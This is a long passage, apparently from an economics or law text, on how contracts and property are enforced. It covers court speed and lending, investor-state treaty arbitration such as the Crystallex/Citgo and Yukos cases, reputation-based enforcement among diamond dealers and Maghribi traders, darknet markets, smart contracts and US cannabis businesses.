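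Calder's position improves as the case goes on. Suppose it spends 8 of the 10 on the arbitration and wins. Enforcement will cost only 2 more and should bring in 80, so the claim is now worth 78. A buyer that would have arbitrated rather than pay 70 now has good reason to pay 78. This may be why Rogers and colleagues found that so many debtors paid once the creditor had gone to court.

Lenders build these values into the interest rate. Suppose a lender needs to earn 5% overall and expects one borrower in ten to default. If it recovers 46 from each defaulted loan of 100, it must charge about 11.6%. If it recovers nothing, it must charge 16.7%. More people may also default once they know that nobody can collect. If two borrowers in ten defaulted, the rate would have to exceed 31%, and many honest borrowers would refuse to pay it. A supplier that gives its customers 60 days to pay is also lending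 to them, so the same reasoning applies to Calder's prices.

### Whether better courts change business

This reasoning is hard to test by comparing places with good and bad courts, because rich places tend to have better courts and also have more lending for many reasons unrelated to their courts. Twenty-eight American states have set up special courts for business disputes since 1992, and Nyarko cites research by Jens Dammann in which companies performed better after these courts were created. But a state may create such a court when its economy is already improving, which could also explain the better performance.

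India provided a better test. Banks there could wait many years for the ordinary courts to decide a claim against a borrower. A 1993 law set up faster debt recovery tribunals, but only for claims above a fixed amount, and the tribunals opened in different states at different times. In *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* (2009), the economist Sujata Visaria used a large Indian bank's records to compare loans above and below that amount, before and after a tribunal opened. A general improvement in a state's economy should have helped both groups of borrowers, so she could separate it from the tribunal's effect.

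Late payment on the average loan fell by 28%. The bank also charged lower interest on new large loans to borrowers of similar quality. The data come from only one bank, but they fit the expectation that borrowers pay more punctually and credit costs less when a lender can collect sooner.

Jacopo Ponticelli and Leonardo Alencar found a related effect in Brazil, where a 2005 bankruptcy reform strengthened the rights of secured lenders. In *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment* (2016), they report that although the reform applied nationwide, firms increased their secured borrowing and investment more in towns with less congested courts, where judges had more time to apply it.

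Faster collection does not help every borrower. In a later study of the Indian tribunals, *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement* (2012), Visaria, Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal and Dilip Mookherjee found that large firms had gained access to credit while small firms had lost some. They attribute this to a limited supply of loans. Once banks could seize collateral more easily, firms with plenty of it wanted to borrow more and outbid firms that had little.

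## How investment treaties protect property abroad

Calder's options against the São Paulo buyer depend on the Brazilian judge having no stake in who wins. Calder would be in a harder position if the Moroccan government took its factory in Morocco, because its opponent would be the state that appoints the judges, writes the law they apply and commands the police who carry out their orders. Calder also has no contract with that government, and so no arbitration clause to rely on.

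### When a company had to ask its own government

Before investment treaties, Calder could only have asked the US government for help. Under the practice called diplomatic protection, a state treats an injury to one of its nationals as an injury to itself. The national normally had to try the local courts first. After that the claim belonged to the government, which could press it, trade it for some other concession or drop it. International law did not require the government to give the national any money it collected. Some governments used force, as Britain, Germany and Italy did in December 1902 when they blockaded Venezuela's ports, partly over debts to their citizens.

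Shareholders had even less protection, as the International Court of Justice made clear in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but had incorporated in Toronto, and Belgium said Belgians owned most of its shares. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Canada protested for some years and then stopped, so Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf.

The court rejected Belgium's claim by 15 votes to 1, without deciding whether Spain had acted unlawfully. It reasoned that any injury Spain had caused was to the company, which was Canadian because it had incorporated and kept its registered office in Canada. Only Canada could bring the claim, and it was not obliged to. The judges feared that if shareholders' governments could also sue, a single dispute might produce claims from many countries. The shareholders were left without a government that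 could sue for them because the law treated the company as separate from them, the same separation that protects shareholders from a company's creditors.

The court pointed out that states could protect shareholders by treaty, and some already had. Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern investment treaty in 1959. In later treaties, each state also consented in advance to arbitration with investors from the other. In 1987 a Hong Kong company that had lost a shrimp farm in Sri Lanka brought the first claim based on such consent. UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026) counts 3,369 investment agreements, at least 44 of them signed in 2025.

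### A claim against Morocco, step by step

Suppose Morocco takes Calder's factory to build public housing. The factory is worth $30 million, and Morocco pays $3 million.

Calder first has to show that it is a protected investor. Treaties protect citizens and legal persons of the other state, so an AI system that was neither would have no claim of its own. Most treaties give a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so Calder counts as American because it is incorporated in Delaware.

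To claim a treaty's protection, a company must also have made an investment. Treaties usually define the word broadly enough to cover land, shares, patents and contract rights. But many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose founding convention of 1965 does not define it. In *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), which concerned two Italian firms that had built a motorway in Morocco, the tribunal looked for a contribution of money or work, some duration, a share of the risk and a benefit to the country's development. Later tribunals have often dropped the development requirement.

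Calder's factory would easily pass this test, but Calder's sale to São Paulo probably would not. In *Joy Mining v. Egypt* (2004), a tribunal treated a contract to supply mining equipment as an ordinary sale and refused to hear the claim.

Next, Calder has to prove a breach. Housing is a public purpose, but $3 million is not adequate compensation for a factory worth $30 million, so the tribunal could order Morocco to pay the other $27 million plus interest. A state can also expropriate indirectly. If Morocco let Calder keep the factory but cancelled its operating license for no good reason, the building might be worth little. Tribunals struggle to separate such cases from ordinary regulation, for which a state owes no compensation.

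Investors often rely instead on the promise of "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have interpreted this vague phrase as forbidding arbitrary decisions and unfair trials, and many also ask whether the state broke a specific assurance. If Morocco had promised Calder a ten-year license in writing and revoked it once the factory was finished, Calder would have a good claim even if the factory kept much of its value.

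Calder and Morocco would each name one arbitrator and try to agree on a third. An ICSID arbitration has no legal seat, so no national court could set the award aside. The losing side can only ask a new committee of three to annul it, on five narrow grounds: an improperly formed tribunal, a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers, corruption, a serious breach of basic procedure, or a failure to give reasons.

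A mistake about the law is not a ground for annulling an award. In 2007 a committee reviewing *CMS v. Argentina* found manifest errors of law in the tribunal's treatment of Argentina's economic emergency. It still left in place the order that Argentina pay $133 million, because it had no power to act as a court of appeal.

Every ICSID member must treat the sum awarded as if it were due under a final judgment of its own courts. Unlike the New York Convention, the ICSID Convention does not let courts refuse enforcement on public policy grounds. But it leaves in place each country's rules on state immunity, which generally allow creditors to seize only property that a foreign state uses for commerce. Creditors cannot seize embassies or warships, and usually cannot seize central bank reserves. A state-owned airline or oil company is a separate legal person that does not normally owe the state's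 debts, so creditors usually cannot seize its commercial property either.

### Choosing a nationality

Because a company's nationality follows its place of incorporation, an investor can choose a treaty by putting a holding company in a country that has one with the host state. The United States has no investment treaty with Venezuela, but the Netherlands had one, and the Texas oil company ConocoPhillips held its Venezuelan projects through Dutch companies. Venezuela objected that the group had moved ownership of the projects to the Netherlands to gain access to arbitration. In 2013 a tribunal found no abuse, partly because the group had continued to invest heavily after the move. A 2019 award in the case gave the companies about $8.7 billion.

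Some investors have used a foreign company to bring claims against their own state. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a Lithuanian publisher that was 99% owned by Ukrainians brought a claim over Ukraine's treatment of its subsidiary. The tribunal's majority accepted the company as Lithuanian because it was incorporated in Lithuania. The tribunal's president dissented, arguing that the ICSID system existed for international investment, not for disputes between a state and its own citizens.

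Many treaties now contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to a company that is owned by investors from outside the treaty countries and does no substantial business where it is incorporated. Pac Rim, a Canadian-owned mining company, moved its incorporation from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in 2007 and later sued El Salvador under a trade agreement that included the United States but not Canada. El Salvador invoked the clause after the case had begun, and the tribunal allowed it in 2012. Tribunals under other treaties have refused to let states invoke the clause that late.

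Such a clause would not affect Calder, because its owners and its Houston headquarters are American, even though the company does no business in Delaware. If a Brazilian group bought Calder and moved everything but its registration to São Paulo, Morocco could deny the company protection.

Tribunals can also reject a claim as an abuse of process if the investor changed its nationality once it could foresee the dispute. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the tobacco group Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia, covered by a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The company began arbitration that November. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case without deciding whether plain packaging breached the treaty, because the group had restructured when a dispute was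 already foreseeable and mainly to bring this claim.

A company that wants treaty protection has to arrange it early, when doing so costs little but the company may not yet know it will need the protection.

### Crystallex and the shares in Delaware

In 2002 the Canadian mining company Crystallex signed a 20-year contract with a Venezuelan state body to develop Las Cristinas, one of the world's largest gold deposits. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project. In 2011 Venezuela nationalized its gold mines and seized the works without compensation, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Crystallex International Corp. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2025) recounts.

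Crystallex filed a claim under the treaty between Canada and Venezuela that same year. The company soon became insolvent, and an American investment fund financed the case in return for a share of the proceeds. In April 2016 the tribunal, sitting in Washington, found that Venezuela had expropriated the investment and treated it unfairly. It awarded Crystallex $1.202 billion plus interest. Canada had not yet joined the ICSID Convention when the case began, so ICSID administered the case under a separate set of rules, and Crystallex had to get the award recognized under the New York Convention. A federal court in Washington recognized it in 2017.

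Venezuela still did not pay. Its most valuable property in the United States was Citgo, the fifth-largest American oil refiner. Venezuela owned the state oil company PDVSA, which owned PDV Holding, which owned Citgo Holding, which owned Citgo. The last three are Delaware corporations. Delaware law treats shares in its corporations as located in Delaware, wherever their owner is. The federal court there therefore had power over PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding, even though PDVSA is in Caracas and Citgo's refineries are mainly on the Gulf Coast.

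But PDVSA did not owe Crystallex anything, so Crystallex had to persuade the court to disregard the separation between the company and the state, much as a creditor does when it asks a court to pierce a corporate veil. In August 2018 the judge agreed that PDVSA was Venezuela's alter ego and let Crystallex attach the shares. The appeals court upheld the ruling in July 2019, noting that PDVSA's presidents had generally been senior cabinet members and that Venezuela made the company pay for government programs and sell oil to the country's allies below market price.

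Entity shielding still protected Citgo's assets. Crystallex could take the shares in PDV Holding but had no claim on Citgo's refineries or gasoline, so Citgo kept operating and its own suppliers and lenders still ranked ahead of Venezuela's creditors.

The ruling led other creditors to file at least 30 further actions. The court ranked the creditors it admitted by the date each had asked to attach the shares. Their claims totaled about $20.7 billion. Crystallex, first in line, was still owed about $1.02 billion after partial payments by Venezuela. ConocoPhillips's treaty award, by then worth about $11.5 billion with interest, ranked fourteenth.

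In November 2025 the judge approved a sale of the shares for about $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. By the court's figures, the sale would pay the claims in the first nine places in line and leave nothing for the tenth, held by a mining company called Gold Reserve that was owed about $1.26 billion. Gold Reserve had backed a rival bid, which it valued at about $2 billion more, according to The Royal Gazette. The judge preferred Amber's bid partly because it was more likely to close.

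PDVSA's 2020 bonds threatened any buyer's plans because they are secured by a pledge of shares in Citgo Holding, one step further down the ownership chain. Federal courts in New York have upheld the bonds.

Gold Reserve and the Venezuelan companies appealed against the sale. *Sovereigns in the spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, lists three issues in the appeal: whether creditors may take PDVSA's property for Venezuela's debts, whether the price was high enough, and whether the court's advisers had conflicts of interest. It also describes the uncertainty after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. In June the appeals court granted Venezuela, which had hired new lawyers, a 60-day postponement, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Grants Venezuela Extension In $5.8B Oil Shares Auction Appeal* (2026). The judges seemed skeptical of the argument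 about bias when they heard the case on October 21, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*.

The sale also needs permission from the US government, because American sanctions block Venezuelan state property. *Does General License 52 authorize the sale of certain shares of CITGO*, guidance from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, requires a specific license before any sale in the case. The Treasury has separately stopped the bondholders from seizing Citgo until December 18, 2026, according to Farnetano (2026), in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*.

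La República's *Gold Reserve solicita a tribunal estadounidense reabrir subasta de Citgo* (2026) reports that Gold Reserve asked the court on November 30, 2026, to reopen the auction because Citgo had become much more valuable. The request cites a bid of $12.13 billion, according to Mann's *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026). A sale at that price would pay Gold Reserve and part of ConocoPhillips's treaty award.

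Fifteen years after it lost the mine, Crystallex is still waiting for the sale. The treaty let it bring a claim itself instead of relying on Canada to do so. But the claim was worth pursuing only because Venezuela happened to own a large business through Delaware companies, and because a court treated PDVSA and the state as one. The US Treasury can still block payment for foreign policy reasons, much as Canada once stopped pursuing Barcelona Traction's claim.

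### Yukos and a state that does not pay

Russia has resisted longer. In 2003 and 2004 its authorities arrested the head of Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, billed the company for billions of dollars in back taxes and auctioned its main oil-producing business, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. The majority shareholders, holding companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man controlled by Russians, brought claims in 2005 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, the largest arbitration award ever made.

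Russia does not belong to the ICSID Convention, so the arbitration had its legal seat in the Netherlands, where courts could set the awards aside. A Dutch court did so in 2016, ruling that Russia's signature alone had not bound it to arbitrate. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, more than twenty years after the auction. Russia still has not paid, and the shareholders must look for its commercial property country by country.

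### How many claims investors bring and win

UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) counts 1,463 known treaty cases up to the end of 2025, at least 56 of them filed that year. Yearly filings since 2022 have stayed below the levels of 2015 to 2021. Parties can keep a case secret, so some of that decline will probably disappear as more cases become known. UNCTAD (2025) reported that its first counts for 2015 to 2022 later grew by about 20%.

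ICSID's figures differ from UNCTAD's because ICSID also counts claims based on contracts or on a country's own investment law, while UNCTAD includes treaty cases that ICSID never handles. ICSID registered 63 new cases in 2025, its second-highest total for a calendar year. By June 2026 it had registered a total of 1,118 cases, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

Some of the new claims arise from the war in Ukraine. The law firm Freshfields cites a count of 24 known cases that directly challenge Russia-related sanctions. Investors filed 13 of them in 2025, and the known claims total about $62 billion.

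Investors lose more often than they win. In UN tallies of concluded cases up to 2023, states had won somewhat over a third and investors somewhat over a quarter, while most of the rest ended in settlement or withdrawal. Mondaq's *ICSID caseload statistics 2025* reports that investors received no damages in 51% of ICSID cases in 2025, against 54% historically. Tribunals awarded money in 20 cases that year, but awarded more than half of the amount claimed in only six. Because investors may inflate their claims, an award that is a small share of the claim may still cover much of the loss.

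### Whether treaties attract investment

Governments sign these treaties mainly to attract foreign companies. If Calder would have built in Morocco without the treaty, Morocco accepted the risk of a $27 million award and got no extra investment from Calder in return.

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether investment treaties increase foreign investment. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess found in 2005 that developing countries received more investment when they signed more treaties with rich countries. But countries often sign treaties while they are also opening their economies in other ways, so those other reforms may explain the increase. In *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021), Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 74 studies. After allowing for journals' preference for positive results, they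 found an average effect too small to matter.

Investment treaties may not be essential for attracting foreign investment. Brazil has been one of the developing world's largest recipients, though it ratified none of the more than a dozen treaties it signed in the 1990s. When Jason Yackee, a law professor, surveyed the top lawyers of large American companies, few considered treaties important to their companies' decisions to invest.

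Treaties may still matter to some projects even if their average effect is near zero. A mine or a power plant costs billions before it earns anything, and its owner cannot move it if the government changes the terms. About a third of all investor–state cases involve energy supply or extraction, according to UNCTAD's *Facts and Figures on Investor–State Dispute Settlement Cases* (2024). A company like Calder needs a treaty less because it could move its machines to another country within a few months.

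### Criticisms and the retreat from treaties

Critics' main objection is that fear of a claim deters governments from regulating. In 2013, New Zealand announced that it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's law before bringing its own plain-packaging rules into effect. Defenders answer that states usually win such cases. Another Philip Morris claim, over Uruguay's cigarette warnings, failed in 2016, and the tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. But a case can take six years, and a government that eventually wins may have postponed the rule in the meantime. A poorer government may not want to risk the legal fees.

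The debate over investment treaties is now mainly about climate. By UNCTAD's count, investors had brought 235 cases over fossil fuels and at least 123 over renewable energy by the end of 2023. Many of the renewable investors sued European states that had cut subsidies promised to wind and solar plants. The same treaties can therefore raise the cost of closing a coal plant and make a state's promises to solar investors more credible.

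Tribunals also contradict one another. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal accepted Argentina's emergency defense for part of the crisis period, though the *CMS* tribunal had rejected that defense in a case about the same crisis and the same treaty. Arbitrators are not bound by earlier awards, and no higher court corrects them. Some critics add that foreign investors get a forum that local firms lack. Supporters reply that local firms have a vote and political connections, which seems true of large firms but not of small ones.

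States have reacted partly by rewriting their treaties. UNCTAD notes that recent agreements continue to refine the clauses on protection and disputes. Other states have withdrawn from treaties. India ended most of its older investment treaties from 2016 onwards, and Venezuela left the ICSID Convention in 2012.

In *Achmea* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia violated EU law, because it let arbitrators decide questions of EU law beyond the control of the EU's courts. In 2020, most member states agreed to end their investment treaties with one another. The court extended its reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021. The EU and Britain both left that treaty in 2025.

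A state can still face claims for years after it leaves an investment treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left in 2016, but in 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay the British oil company Rockhopper €190 million plus interest for refusing permission to develop an offshore field. A committee annulled that award in 2025 because an arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him.

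Spain lost many of the renewable-energy cases but has refused to pay investors from other European countries, arguing that EU law forbids payment. The investors have gone to courts outside the EU, and in August 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American judges had jurisdiction to hear their claims. Much like Crystallex, they hold awards that their debtor rejects and are searching for its commercial property in countries whose courts will seize it.

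## How businesses manage when they cannot use courts or banks

Calder's buyer in São Paulo might pay the last $1 million it owes even if no court could force it to, because it will want spare parts. Some trades enforce promises largely through reputation, exclusion, deposits or software instead of state courts, a practice known as private ordering. Other businesses, such as American cannabis companies and sanctioned Russian firms, want to use courts and banks but have lost access to some of them.

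### When honesty pays without a court

Suppose a supplier earns b in each period of honest trade. It could instead cheat once, say by taking a payment and sending nothing, and earn B in that period. Income in the next period is worth δ times as much to it as income now, where δ is below 1 because later money is worth less and the business might end for unrelated reasons. If the supplier cheats, then with probability q its customers find out and never deal with it again. If they don't find out, trade continues as before.

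Honest trade is worth b + δb + δ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). A supplier that cheats once gets B now and has a chance of 1 − q of keeping its later trade, worth δb/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

b(1 − δ + δq)/(1 − δ) ≥ B.

If b = 10, B = 50 and δ = 0.9, a 0.5 chance of losing all later trade makes the left side 55. That is more than B, so the supplier stays honest. At a chance of 0.4, the left side is 46, which is less than B, so the supplier cheats. The threshold is about 0.44.

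Patience matters as much as detection. If δ falls to 0.8, perhaps because the supplier expects to close soon, all its honest trade is worth only 50, so even certain discovery would barely deter it from cheating. With q at 0.4 and δ back at 0.9, the supplier would stay honest if it also lost a deposit of 10 as soon as anyone caught it, because the expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 covers the gap between 46 and 50.

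In *Economic Governance 2*, Dixit (2007) uses a similar condition to show that mediocre courts can weaken private enforcement of deals. Suppose a supplier whom everyone shuns could still earn 4 a period through contracts that a court would enforce. With q at 0.5, cheating would be worth 113 and honesty 100. Without those contracts, cheating would be worth 95, less than honesty.

### Why news and names matter

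The probability q depends on whether the supplier's future customers hear about the cheating, can tell who did it, and act on the news. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, points out that shunning a cheater can mean giving up a profitable deal, so each trader would prefer to leave the shunning to others. A group can threaten to shun anyone who deals with the cheater, but such rules work only partly. Princeton's honor code, for example, requires students to report cheating in exams, but in surveys more than 60% said they would not turn in a friend.

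News of cheating is also less likely to reach distant traders. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models traders around a circle who meet their neighbors most often and hear most about cheating nearby. If the circle is small enough, everyone is honest with everyone. When it grows past a critical size, honesty usually declines even between pairs who would have trusted each other before, because a victim's complaint no longer reaches everyone the cheater may meet next. Mid-sized communities do worst because they are too large to police themselves but too small to justify the cost of courts.

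Online, a cheater can also change names. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that when new names are free and players sometimes make mistakes, a large community can't do much better than to treat all newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". With the numbers above, if customers always discover cheating but the supplier can return the next period under a new name, cheating stops paying only if every newcomer must trade for six periods without profit. An honest newcomer's future profits are then worth 53 instead of 100.

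An entry fee of 45 would also deter cheating, and somebody would at least receive the money, but it would keep out honest people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick prefer a third party that gives each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace without revealing who holds it. Everyone then has to trust the third party not to give anyone a second pseudonym.

### Diamond dealers in New York

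Diamond dealers often sell on 30 or 60 days' credit, so a buyer could leave with the stones and never pay. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, describes how the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members, dealt with this risk. Members sealed a bargain with a handshake and a few words. They had to bring any diamond dispute with another member to the club's own arbitrators, and a member who went to court instead risked a fine or expulsion.

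Members of the diamond exchange brought it roughly 150 disputes a year, of which only 30 to 40 went to judgment. The arbitrators had to decide within ten days of the hearing, while a New York court could take up to three years. If the loser paid promptly, the exchange kept the case secret. If the loser had not paid after ten working days, the exchange posted the judgment on its premises with the debtor's photograph and told the other diamond exchanges in its twenty-member world federation.

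In the formula, the photographs raised q. Club membership raised b, because members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States and a dealer outside the club had trouble finding stock. The arbitrators could also punish conduct that a court would treat lightly. After one dealer mislaid a stone and wrongly accused another of stealing it, they made the accuser apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

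Bernstein thinks dealers preferred this system mainly because courts compensate them badly. A dealer who has to wait three years for his money may miss other deals and fail to pay his own suppliers, but a judge will usually treat those losses as too speculative to count.

The club's private bankruptcy rules were harsher than the state's. A member who could not pay had to hand over his assets and arrange to eventually repay all his debts, because the club never canceled any. A member who traded for a corporation also gave up limited liability in his dealings with other members.

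State law still backed the club. New York courts would refuse to hear a dispute that the members had agreed to arbitrate, and they could turn the club's award into a court judgment. A loser who forced the winner to go to court owed an extra 15% for legal costs. Winners rarely had to go to court, which Bernstein attributes to reputation, but her evidence can't show how dealers would have behaved if the courts had not backed the club.

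The club also suspended members more often than it expelled them, because an expelled dealer has no further trade to lose and may sue.

Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that diamond merchants trust one another less than they used to and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Bernstein had already noticed that grading certificates and published price lists were letting in less expert dealers and cutting profit margins. When margins are lower, a dealer has less to lose by cheating.

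### Did the Maghribi traders use courts?

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo would send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Hundreds of the traders' letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. In 1989 the economist Avner Greif used them to argue that the traders kept agents honest by threatening that if an agent cheated one Maghribi, the others would refuse to hire him. Economists have cited his account ever since as proof that long-distance trade can work without courts.

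Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject the claim that Maghribi merchants enforced their contracts by boycott. They describe merchants who registered their partnerships with a court, sued one another before Jewish judges and took large debts to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The merchants also formed partnerships with Muslims, whom a Maghribi boycott could not have disciplined. Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news traveled fast enough for a boycott. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

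In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replies to his critics that he never denied that the traders used courts. He counts at most four lawsuits over agents among all the cases the critics cite, and at most six trade disputes among 745 documents in the main collection. Jewish courts were slow and had little power to compel anyone. One merchant waited about ten years for a partner's accounts before authorizing a lawsuit.

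Greif's best example of the boycott is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. By one historian's account, he later cleared his name but still struggled to keep his associates or find new ones. A boycott can thus ruin an honest trader, who has no way to appeal it.

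The number of lawsuits does not settle the argument. As Greif himself says, courts may hear few cases either because they are useless or because the threat of going to court works so well. Edwards and Ogilvie add that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in a synagogue's storeroom. Greif replies that many such papers did survive there, and that they show the traders using courts for property, marriages and debts but hardly ever against agents.

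The two sides have also moved closer. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, finds that group reputation did help with enforcement, though differently from how Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, uses more than 200 of the letters to show how tight clusters of traders, linked by a few go-betweens, might have managed with little or no help from courts.

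The traders evidently used both reputation and law, and the dispute is about how much each contributed. Their example is therefore a weak precedent for commerce without courts.

### Online drug markets

People who buy and sell illegal drugs can't go to court. Since 2011 many of them have traded on hidden websites that allow payment in cryptocurrency. Buyers rate sellers, as they do on eBay. The sites hold each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery or staff settle a complaint.

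Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist, tracked Silk Road, the first large online drug market, for *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013). The site had sales of about $1.2 million a month in 2012. Buyers gave positive ratings 97.8% of the time and negative ones 1.4%. In *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (2019), V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin analyzed more than 1.5 million sales on these markets and also found few bad ratings. Sellers who received them lost sales and were more likely to leave the market.

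Newcomers seem to start at the disadvantage that Friedman and Resnick predicted. Kyle Soska and Christin followed 16 sites for *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015) and found that about 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1% made just over half of all sales.

A buyer who gives a high rating can tell whether the parcel arrived but may not be able to judge what is in it. Fernando Caudevilla and colleagues (2016) tested 219 samples that buyers had sent to a Spanish laboratory. About nine in ten contained the advertised drug, but roughly half the cocaine samples also contained another substance, most often levamisole, a deworming drug that buyers can't taste and that can damage the immune system. Buyers chose which samples to send, so the shares in the whole market may differ.

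The greater weakness is that the site's operators hold everyone's money. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, vanished with about $12 million of their users' cryptocurrency. Empire Market's operators took roughly $30 million in August 2020. Users call these thefts exit scams. In 2024 the operator of Incognito Market went further and threatened to publish users' records unless they paid him.

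Dixit analyzed the same problem in the Sicilian Mafia, whose members sometimes guarantee deals between strangers. The guarantor's fee must be low enough for honest traders to afford, but high enough that he values future fees more than what he could gain by cheating once. Silk Road earned about $92,000 a month in commission. A site with the same sales that held payments for two weeks would have about $600,000 in escrow, more than six months' commission. In *Drugs and the Darknet* (2017), the EU's drugs agency and Europol found that such markets lasted a little over eight months on average. An operator who expects the police to shut down his site soon has little reason not to steal the money in escrow.

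Bhaskar and his colleagues found no sign that Evolution's exit or the police closures of other sites drove buyers or sellers away for long. New sites quickly took over, but Evolution's users had no way to recover their money.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that moves digital assets when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract could replace the escrow that a drug market's operators hold. In a common design, the buyer, the seller and a referee each have a key, and any two keys release the money, so the referee can't steal it alone. The referee could still take a bribe to side with a dishonest seller.

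These programs work well when all the information they need is on the ledger. A borrower can lock up cryptocurrency worth $150 and borrow $100 of another. If the collateral's value falls below a set level, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. Nobody has to check the borrower's credit or sue. Kaihua Qin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021), counted about $807 million of collateral sold this way on four lending services over two years.

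But the borrower must already own more than the loan is worth. Someone who holds cryptocurrency and wants to keep it may accept that. Calder's buyer needs credit because it doesn't yet have $4 million, so this kind of loan wouldn't help it.

Delivery is a harder problem. A program could hold the $4 million and pay Calder when the machines arrive in São Paulo and fill 200 cartons a minute, but it can't observe either fact. Someone has to report them, and that person controls the payment. If the parties trust an inspector to do this, they could let the inspector hold the money too. The program can check whether a buyer got the right digital file by comparing a short code computed from its contents with the expected one. It can't check a packaging machine that way, or judge whether a consultant's advice was good.

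Programs also contain mistakes. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. The code permitted every step, so most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger to undo the loss. A minority who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. A court can correct an unfair result in a single contract without splitting the system that everyone else uses.

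Some services decide disputes for businesses that cannot use courts. Kleros, for example, pays anonymous jurors in cryptocurrency to decide disputes online. In a Mexican rent dispute, an arbitrator based his award on the Kleros jurors' decision, but the landlord still needed a Mexican court to enforce the award against the tenant.

### US cannabis companies

Cannabis companies can incorporate, own property and pay state taxes in many American states, so they keep the entity shielding that state company law gives them. But federal law has long classified cannabis as a Schedule I drug, the most restricted category of illegal drugs.

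That partly changed on April 23, 2026, when a federal order moved state-licensed medical cannabis to the less restrictive Schedule III. In *Federal Rescheduling Sets The Stage For Marijuana Business Acquisitions*, Lynch (2026) sees an opening for drug and farming companies to buy medical cannabis businesses. A federal appeals court in Washington refused opponents' request to freeze the rule while they challenged it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*.

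Medical marijuana businesses now have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which set a deadline of November 29 for early applicants. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that rules designed for pharmaceutical drugs are disrupting the state medical markets. The order does not cover recreational sales, which still break federal law. Law360's *Cannabis Atty Org Urges DEA To Air Rescheduling Hearings* describes separate hearings on moving marijuana in general to Schedule III.

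A business that sells Schedule I or II drugs can deduct the cost of its stock from its federal taxable income, but not ordinary expenses such as rent and wages. If an incorporated shop has sales of 100 and spends 50 on stock and 40 on rent and wages, it makes 10 before tax but owes 21% of 50, or 10.5. The consultancy Whitney Economics estimated that the cannabis industry paid about $1.8 billion more tax in 2022 than ordinary businesses would have. The rule doesn't apply to medical businesses whose products are in Schedule III.

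A company that the federal courts turn away loses the protection of bankruptcy, which immediately halts creditors' claims nationwide and lets a judge approve a plan that binds creditors who voted against it. Federal courts have generally refused cannabis businesses this protection, because a court-appointed trustee would have to hold and sell an illegal drug. A Colorado judge who turned away a couple in the trade called the result devastating for them, and an appeal panel upheld the decision in 2015. Federally registered medical businesses now have a better argument for bankruptcy protection, but registration does not help recreational shops.

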